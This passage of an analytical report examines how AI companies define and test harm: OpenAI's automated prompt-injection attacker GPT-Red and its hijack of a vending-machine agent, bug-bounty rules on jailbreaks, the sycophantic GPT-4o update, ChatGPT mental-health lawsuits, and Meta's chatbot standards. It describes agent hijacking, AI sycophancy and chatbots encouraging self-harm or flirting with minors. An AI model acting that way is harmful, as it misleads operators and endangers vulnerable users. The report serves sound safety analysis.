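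GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models learned at the same time through self-play. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a valid failure. The defenders were rewarded for both resisting the attack and completing their original task, because a model could otherwise resist every malicious email by not reading any email at all. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

Each training scenario had its own threat model, which specified what would count as success and what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. OpenAI had automated the attacks, but GPT-Red still needed a definition of harm for every scenario. The Hacker News (2026) listed some of the sample attacks, all of which were security harms or fraud, including fraudulent payment instructions, the theft of cloud credentials and the disabling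 of two-factor authentication.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of an existing set of scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Each attacked GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent.

OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side made, which makes the gap harder to interpret. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, three attempts per scenario would succeed in about 14 per cent of scenarios, and 36 attempts would succeed in about 84 per cent. More attempts alone could therefore produce a gap of this size. This hardly matters to a company defending its product, because a real attacker can also automate repeated attempts, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know whether GPT-Red is better than a person at thinking of attacks.

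OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a live agent, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had built for OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the machine and a simulation to practise on, where it could see how the agent responded to each attack. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest the machine allowed. It got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents. It also cancelled another customer's order.

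The failure is that the wrong person got the agent to change prices, order stock and cancel orders. None of these actions is harmful in itself, and all sound like part of the job, so a judge who saw only the agent's text might find nothing wrong. OpenAI disclosed the faults and said in July 2026 that new safeguards were still being tested.

In another trial, OpenAI set GPT-Red against a coding agent in ten scenarios involving data theft. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them, and used less text, than GPT-5.5, an ordinary model instructed to attack. Neither trial ran one model both as a chatbot and as an agent, so OpenAI's results can't show how much of the danger comes from the model and how much from its access. At least some comes from access, because a model that could only talk could not have done any of the three things in the vending machine case.

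To fix the flaws that GPT-Red found, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. ("Direct" usually means that the attacker addresses the model without hiding the command in an email or web page.) An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on the new model. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals. These are large improvements, but the 0.05 per cent figure measures resistance to the attacker that the model had trained against, and OpenAI says that further training has turned up new attacks that break existing models.

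OpenAI seems not to have settled whether prompt injection is a safety or a security problem. It filed its announcement of GPT-Red under "Safety" and its post on the browser agent under "Security", although both describe automated red-teaming against prompt injection.

### What the bug bounties pay for

A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to tell them which flaws qualify, so bug bounty rules are among the few definitions of harm that companies publish. The rules at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI are more similar than their wording suggests.

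| | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes an assistant leak someone else's data | A security vulnerability, critical if the victim need do nothing | Covered as data theft, although prompt injection as such is out of scope | Covered by the safety bounty if it works at least half the time |
| A jailbreak produces only offensive text | A content issue, normally unpaid | Out of scope | Out of scope |
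| Where a content problem goes | The Security Response Center, under the heading "AI derived harm" | The feedback button in the product, which reaches AI safety teams | No general route in the bounty; occasional private schemes for chosen harms |

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its result. If an attacker can take another user's data or act in that user's name, the flaw is "critical" if the attack works without any action by the user and "important" if the user has to click. Content problems, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and unfair treatment of a group, get no severity rating. Microsoft's staff decide only whether each one is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user was interacting with the model.

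Payment follows the same division. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of the assistant, pays from $250 to $30,000. Prompt injection falls in a category capped at $8,000, while conventional code injection can earn the full $30,000. An injection that affects only the person who wrote it typically earns nothing. Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product with the EchoLeak flaw, for only 30 days in February and March 2026, and only for researchers in a hacking event. Reports outside a particular scheme may still qualify under the company's standard policy.

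Google's reward scheme excludes prompt injection by name. But according to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. A researcher who uses a hidden instruction to steal a document can presumably claim for the theft. Google's rewards therefore depend mostly on the consequence of an attack rather than the method, which is close to Microsoft's position.

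*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why jailbreaks are different. First, a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Second, Google rewards the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same bug. Third, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

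They also describe how hard it is to reproduce a fault in a system that gives different answers to the same input. When a reported attack fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault appears once in a hundred tries. In that last case, a tester who tried 100 times would still have a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, also give a practical reason for reporting content problems through the feedback button. The button records the model version and the surrounding conversation, and Google's AI safety teams need both to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

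These are good reasons for a bounty to exclude jailbreaks, but most of them also apply to prompt injection. There may be just as many ways to word a malicious email as a jailbreak, the results are just as erratic, and OpenAI addressed prompt injection by retraining the model. Only the first reason, that a jailbreak usually affects nobody else, distinguishes the two. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft applied the same test on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024). He said the company would act immediately on an injection that could harm other users, but was less sure about one that only made the AI behave slightly differently.

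This rule works well for deciding when to pay hackers, because a hacker who tricks a chatbot into insulting him hasn't been harmed enough to justify an $8,000 payment. But it is a poor general definition of harm because it treats the person in the conversation as an attacker. If that person is a teenager asking for help, a bad answer can harm them even if nobody else sees it.

Unlike the others, OpenAI puts agent hijacking in its safety bounty, though it sends unauthorised access to features or data to its security bounty. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify, which keeps staff from chasing faults they can't reproduce. This rule also excludes some dangerous hijacks, because an attacker can keep sending emails until an unreliable injection works.

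All three companies also discount harmful information that people can easily find elsewhere. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return what a search engine would, Microsoft's weapons category covers only information that is not readily public, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an older document, ruled out harmful uses of AI that other tools already allowed. This makes sense for instructions but little sense for abuse or encouragement to self-harm, which hurt the reader just as much when similar material is easy to find online.

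The exclusion of jailbreaks does not always hold when the possible harm is severe enough. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited specialists to look for a single jailbreak that would get the company's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The objections about duplicates and endless variation still applied, but OpenAI could narrow the task enough that they mattered little.

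### Whether security teams should be responsible

Luke Stephens, the founder of a security consultancy, argues for using security specialists. In *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, he defines the work as attacking real applications that contain AI to find security weaknesses. He considers checking whether a model will say bad things part of AI safety research. He argues that the job takes a person with an attacker's intuition, because models respond unpredictably and a tester has to notice an odd reply and follow it up. He says most of what such testers find is already familiar to security staff, such as data leaking through links, as it did in EchoLeak.

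Stephens has a commercial interest in this definition. His consultancy sells offensive security work, and HackerOne, which published the article, promotes its own AI security services on the same page. He says that the experts all seem to agree with him but cites only one, a hacker known as Rez0, and he admits that his own poll on the question settled nothing. Sinha and colleagues, who have less of a stake in the definition, support part of his case, since they too want testers to attack the whole product.

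The argument from skill has weakened since GPT-Red. If a model can beat human testers by 84 per cent to 13, attacking may soon be the easiest part of red-teaming. People will still have to write the threat models and decide what counts as success. For the vending machine, this took some knowledge of shopkeeping as well as hacking.

The better argument for security teams is that they get faults fixed. EchoLeak was privately reported, fixed and publicly recorded within six months, through a process that existed long before Copilot. Google's bounty received more than 140 reports on generative AI in its first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate that Brown and Jaycox say is close to that of Google's other bounties. So the old procedure seems to cope with AI faults, at least those Google chose to accept. It still depends on having enough staff to read the reports.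 In October 2026, Google paused a separate bounty for open-source software because it received too many AI submissions (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

Others worry about what this procedure leaves out. Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that nobody knows how to test for normal users, and Gillespie and colleagues want to know whose values the testers apply. Salesforce sides with them in practice by giving the testing to its responsible-AI staff. It also sells the products, so it benefits from presenting its customers as harmless and its own testing as thorough. But its sneaker example is a good one. No attacker took part and no data went missing, so a security team using the usual severity formula would score the fault at zero, even though the marketer would probably just use the list.

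Security teams have the stronger claim to run the attacks and track the repairs for an agent that can read mail and spend money, because its worst failures are actions it takes without authority. They have a much weaker claim to define harm for the whole product. Suppose a manager asks Copilot to summarise a year of feedback on two employees, and it describes the woman as abrasive and the man, on the same evidence, as decisive. Under Microsoft's published rules, this would be a fairness issue with no severity rating, even though a leaked file in the same product was rated 9.3. Microsoft could set a severity scale and a deadline for such faults without calling them security vulnerabilities, but it would need people from outside computer security to judge how serious they are.

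## ChatGPT as a confidant: harm to users who are not attacking anything

In April 2025 OpenAI had staff who judged how its chatbot came across to people, separately from its security. Some of them had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled people's anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), even though these users weren't trying to break anything.

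### The checks that the update passed

OpenAI trains a chat model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the click-based reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from a few days earlier, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

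Before the release, OpenAI put the model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of quality | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, with some questions about suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Hands-on "vibe checks" by expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
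| A/B test, which compares two versions on real users | Clicks, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users liked it |

Of these, OpenAI describes only the safety tests as able to block a launch. It used red teams for its most capable new models and for risky new kinds of product. A personality change in an existing chatbot probably counted as neither, and OpenAI has not said whether a red team tested the update.

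None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI had a written definition of the harm but no test for it, whereas Microsoft's red team had started testing conversations with distressed users before it had finished defining a bad reply.

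The A/B test was poorly suited to filling the gap because it counted thumbs-up clicks, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would therefore score well. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem of an outage. During an outage, though, monitoring usually shows that something is wrong, while here some of the fault appeared as good test results.

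### Testers' doubts against users' clicks

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and chose to launch because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, and the process took about a day.

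Four employees later told The New York Times that people in the A/B tests preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the Khaleej Times reprint of the investigation. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check and said the version felt off. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reported that the team had found the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

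The published accounts don't show whether the testers named the problem or had only a vague unease. If they named it, management had the finding it needed and overruled it; otherwise, OpenAI mainly lacked a test. OpenAI concedes that launching was "the wrong call".

That is easy to say in hindsight. OpenAI had made several major changes to GPT-4o's personality over the previous year, and testers may have felt uneasy about some that turned out to be harmless. It is hard to say how much weight managers should have given the testers' doubts without knowing how often such doubts prove right. Still, the numbers did not measure what worried the testers, so good numbers were a poor reason to dismiss the worry.

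OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as problems that can block a launch, and to block one on testers' judgement alone even when the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some users, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. A tester's impression can now formally count against a release, but OpenAI did not say who would weigh it against the commercial case for launching.

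OpenAI also admitted that it had not been paying much attention to people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. Many users were confiding in ChatGPT while OpenAI was still testing it as something closer to a general assistant. A company can describe its product's deployment context carefully at launch and be wrong a year later because people have started using the product differently.

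### From self-harm to psychosis and emotional reliance

Withdrawing the update did not end the problems, some of which had begun earlier. The Star (2025), which also reprinted the New York Times investigation, dated one of the first signs to March 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were getting emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

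In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. Its first safeguards focused on people in immediate danger of hurting themselves. They could miss the post's example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and cheerfully says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. He hasn't asked for anything forbidden, but a chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity may encourage him.

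By October, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI was working on three kinds of harm: psychosis, mania and similar emergencies; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, in which someone becomes attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies for future models.

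One of the measures that had favoured the April update, the number of daily visits, does not distinguish emotional reliance from healthy use. A user who returns every day looks like a success in an A/B test, but the habit may be a symptom of reliance if that user has stopped seeing friends.

The table gives OpenAI's figures. "New" means the version of GPT-5 that it released in October 2025, and "old" the version from August.

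| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Answers that met OpenAI's standard in automated tests, old and new | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers as clinicians judged them, new GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

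These small percentages represent large numbers of people. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October percentages still held, about 1.35 million people a week would be showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would be showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people would be in both groups.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 would show those signs. The detector would correctly flag 135 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Small changes in method could therefore change OpenAI's estimates considerably, as the company acknowledges.

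### What the clinicians did

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, analysed and rated the models' answers, and advised OpenAI on its approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in each area and had outside experts review its definitions and policies.

The clinicians who graded more than 1,800 answers as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another between 71 and 77 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. Two graders who each called four answers in five desirable, choosing at random, would agree 68 per cent of the time, and with an even split they would agree half the time. OpenAI does not give the split, so it is unclear how far the clinicians beat chance. Good therapists also differ about what to say to a frightened person, so the disagreement does not mean that the clinicians were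 careless.

The automated tests, which use language models as graders, suggest much more progress than the clinicians found. On psychosis and mania, bad answers fell from 73 to 8 per cent of the total, a drop of about 89 per cent, while the clinicians found a drop of 39 per cent. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse in such emergencies than the first GPT-5, so one would expect their figure to be larger. The results are closer on suicide and self-harm, the oldest category, where the automated tests show a drop of 61 per cent and the clinicians found one of 52 per cent.

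The clinicians probably saw different conversations, which may explain part of this gap. Another likely cause is how OpenAI built the tests. OpenAI said in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had chosen cases its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly and almost any different model would do somewhat better. OpenAI also used its guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score shows that the model learned the guides but is weaker evidence that the guides are right. The clinicians' figures seem safer to rely on, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and published the results itself.

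### Why a test of single messages misses the harm

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT in March that he has stopped seeing his friends, and in April that everyone would manage better without him. In May he asks how to find a new home for his dog. A tester who sees only the last message would rightly approve a list of animal charities. Anyone who had read the earlier messages would be alarmed and would want the chatbot to ask how he is doing before answering.

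In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" over a long exchange. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer its training should have prevented. A test that stops after one reply would miss the later failure.

In other conversations no single reply is clearly wrong. A chatbot that agrees once that a user's family doesn't understand her is sympathetic, but if it agrees every night for three months it may help to cut her off from them. A grader who marked the replies one at a time might pass them all. Microsoft's testers could test their image generator for bias by running each prompt 50 times, but nobody can repeat three months of a user's life 50 times. Even a long simulation leaves out part of the harm, because a scripted test user doesn't become lonelier from talking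 to the chatbot.

OpenAI has nonetheless made the conversations in its tests longer. By October 2025 it had a set of long, difficult conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable on them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, describes new methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Three months later, OpenAI turned to risks that build up across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Mental-health professionals advised on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The work covers suicide, self-harm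 and harm to others. OpenAI did not mention extending it to emotional reliance, which may be the slowest of these harms to develop.

OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. For exchanges spread over several conversations, it reported gains of 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 52 per cent for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It did not publish the underlying rates, so an improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90.

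The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a warning sign. Even accurate summaries reduce privacy, because the company has to keep a record of a user's past crises to recognise a later one.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, gave him information about methods of suicide and offered to draft a note. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the case concerns GPT-4o as OpenAI normally ran it.

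The Raines argue that OpenAI rushed its safety review before launching GPT-4o in May 2024 and tested the model in the wrong way. They infer from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o on single prompts, where it scored 100 per cent for handling requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested it in multi-turn conversations.

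This is good evidence that the perfect score was misleading, but conversation length may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI says it deliberately made its newer tests hard, so the questions probably changed as well. A fair comparison would give the model the same request at the start of a conversation and again after a hundred messages.

The parents also object to how OpenAI rewrote its definition of harm. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, the Model Spec instructed ChatGPT to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines say OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking.

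They somewhat overstate the rules. They describe the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote defines self-harm as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. The 2025 version still said that the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. Continuing the conversation is also defensible, because someone who admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a flat refusal may not tell anyone else. The stronger objection is that OpenAI told its model to keep talking, and later acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. That instruction can therefore be dangerous over three hundred exchanges, even if it makes sense for one.

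OpenAI denies responsibility. Its court filing called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively.

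The court will have to decide what caused his death, but a tester can judge whether the replies were failures without waiting for a verdict. If ChatGPT offered to help a suicidal boy write a suicide note, it failed, even if it had also mentioned a helpline many times. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals may well be correct, but we can learn little about the conversation from it, because a test that checks only whether a reply mentions help would have passed all 100.

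### The later cases

Other families and users have sued since. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into a week. The allegation concerns the 2024 launch, a year before the update that OpenAI withdrew. If true, it would mean that staff had twice raised doubts about versions of the same model and been overruled.

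San Francisco's Superior Court has brought many of the suits together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion that lists five deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Protections for teenagers, such as the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, would not have covered the three adults. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), the proceeding also names Microsoft as a defendant and was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

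Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October 2026. Two plaintiffs say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15 and, according to his family's lawyers, had no history of mental-health problems. They allege that over three months of philosophical discussion, ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. These are one side's claims in a press release. If the lawyers' description is accurate, the early conversations may have contained no forbidden request or sign of distress for a detector to find, and a rule against discussing philosophy with a teenager would be absurd.

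### Who did the four jobs

| | April 2025 | After the changes of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining harm | OpenAI, through the Model Spec and its safety policies | OpenAI, with clinicians reviewing its definitions |
| Running tests | OpenAI's automated tests, its expert testers, and users in A/B tests | The same, with added tests for sycophancy, distress and reliance, and clinicians rating answers |
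| Fixing faults | OpenAI staff, who changed the system prompt and restored the old model; teams not named | OpenAI staff, through retraining and new product features; teams not named |
| Deciding on release | Management, according to The Decoder; individuals not named | Not public |

The clinicians now play a large part in defining and recognising harm, but OpenAI has not published any role for them in release decisions. The company also chooses which conversations they see. It has not disclosed what score on the new tests would stop a launch, or who could make an exception. OpenAI reorganised its safety work in 2026, so the duties of the teams described in 2025 may have changed.

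OpenAI can also alert someone who knows the user when its safeguards detect a crisis. Parents can receive alerts about their teenagers, and since 2026 adults have been able to name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT may notify, according to OpenAI's announcement of the feature. The contact gets a message with advice on how to help. This could save someone's life, but a user who has become attached to ChatGPT at the expense of everyone else may have no one to name.

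## Meta's chatbots: harm defined by policy and legal staff

Meta's written rule on chatbots and romance allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, so testing the chatbots against that rule would not have exposed the problem. OpenAI, by contrast, had a written rule against sycophancy but no test for it.

The rule was part of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document that Reuters obtained and reported on in August 2025. The document was more than 200 pages long, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' reprint of the Reuters report. It covered the company's general assistant, Meta AI, and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

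### What the standards allowed

The standards defined which replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. If the standards list flirting with a 14-year-old as acceptable, a contractor rating such a reply has no grounds for marking it down, and training will not discourage the model from writing more like it. A tester who uses the same standards has no grounds for reporting the reply either.

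Many of the entries were very specific. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with her hands over her breasts, the chatbot could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The document showed the fish picture next to the kind of picture the user presumably wanted, which was labeled "unacceptable". Testers rarely get guidance this concrete, and Feffer and colleagues found some exercises with no statement of harm. But some of the limits Meta's staff set were still wrong.

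| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Romance and minors | Romantic or sensual conversation with a child, including compliments on the child's looks | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| False information | Invented stories, even about a living person's health, with a statement that they are untrue | Definitive legal, medical or financial advice |
| Demeaning statements | Text that demeans people for a protected characteristic, such as an argument that one race is less intelligent | Other hate speech |
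| Violent pictures | Someone punching or kicking an adult, even an elderly one | Death and gore |

According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The standards set a minimum, and a company can have good reasons to keep a minimum low. A chatbot that refused to discuss love at all could not help a 15-year-old write an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or decide what to say to a classmate. But the standards also allowed the chatbot to play the role of an admirer, which neither task requires.

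The ban on definitive advice seems to have depended partly on wording, since the example of forbidden language was "I recommend". A chatbot that stated a wrong dose as fact could do as much damage, and a tester looking for forbidden phrases might miss the error.

Meta's staff expected children to use its chatbots and still allowed the chatbots to flirt with them. One example in their standards involved an eight-year-old, although Meta's minimum age is 13. US Senator Ed Markey pointed out this contradiction in a letter urging the company to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. Knowing the deployment context helps a company see who could get hurt, but its staff still have to decide what they will not accept.

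### Who approved the rules

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards. They were largely free to choose their own rules, unlike Chinese companies, which have to work from official lists of forbidden content. Reuters mentioned no child psychologist or doctor among those who approved the standards, though Meta may have consulted some.

The rules resemble those a social media company writes for its users' posts, with exceptions for public figures and labels for false stories. Evelyn Douek, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different from the platform producing it itself. Stanford Law School's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) summarises her comments, including her puzzlement that Meta would allow the passage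 on race.

After Reuters sent questions, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised. The company had no comment on the race example and declined to release the revised standards.

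Stone's explanation implies that Meta had a general policy against sexualising children, but also a working document with examples that permitted some of it. Contractors who had to rate thousands of replies would probably have relied on the examples.

### Broken rules and harmful rules

Testing whether a chatbot follows its rules can catch cases where it harms a child by breaking a good rule, but not cases where it harms a child by following a bad one.

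Suppose a tester poses as a 14-year-old in 200 conversations. The chatbot flirts in 60 of them, and in four of those it goes on to sexual role play. If the rules allow flirting but forbid sexual role play, the tester reports four failures (2 per cent). If the company then forbids flirting too, the same conversations contain 60 failures (30 per cent), although nobody has changed the model.

More testing would not help, even with an automated attacker like GPT-Red, because under the original rules the flirting would pass every time.

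When a model breaks a rule, engineers can retrain it or add a filter, but if the rule itself is harmful, the people who approved it have to change it. Testers need a way to tell those people that a permitted reply is dangerous.

Meta probably had both problems. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the company's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers. Stone said Meta's policies prohibited such conversations but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Until Reuters obtained the standards, an outsider who read one of these conversations could not tell whether it broke Meta's rules. Willison (2025) found it understandable but frustrating that Meta had kept the document confidential, because such documents are among the best guides to how a chatbot will behave.

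Testers can discover that a rule is harmful if they don't have to use the rules to judge what they see. The crowdworkers Anthropic paid in 2022 decided for themselves what counted as bad, and most of them would surely have objected to a chatbot making romantic advances to a child.

A company can also measure what happens to its users. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from a lawsuit over Facebook and Instagram, describes an example. In 2019 Meta's staff looked at which accounts Instagram was recommending to groomers, adults who approach children for sex, and found that 26 per cent belonged to teenagers. A count of rule-breaking posts would have missed this, because Instagram could recommend those accounts without any post breaking a content rule.

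Meta does publish such counts. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified that they measure the company's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems are. The court found that the reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users.

### Automating the risk reviews

A review before launch gives someone outside the product team a chance to object, even to something the rules allow. Meta began automating most of these reviews in the spring of 2025. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, which cover privacy, harm to minors, and the spread of false or toxic content. People had previously done almost all of these assessments.

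Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and sets requirements for dealing with them. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or those where the product team wants advice. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it.

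This change moved much of the power over release from the assessors to the product teams. Someone on the product team now also has to recognise when a risk is new. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, doubted that product teams would do this well. Krieger said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

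Other current and former employees, speaking anonymously, were blunter. A former executive expected "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" and therefore more harm. An employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible" because the reviewers were there to provide a human view of how things could go wrong. Another former employee thought the plan was self-defeating because outsiders who scrutinize Meta's launches regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

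Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the software's decisions. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the internal documents showed that Meta was considering automating assessments of AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for platforms, would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

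The case for automation is reasonable. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that people can do only so much in a given time and that software could reduce duplicated effort, though she wanted humans to check it. Microsoft uses a similar questionnaire, but people there still review the sensitive cases and can add requirements.

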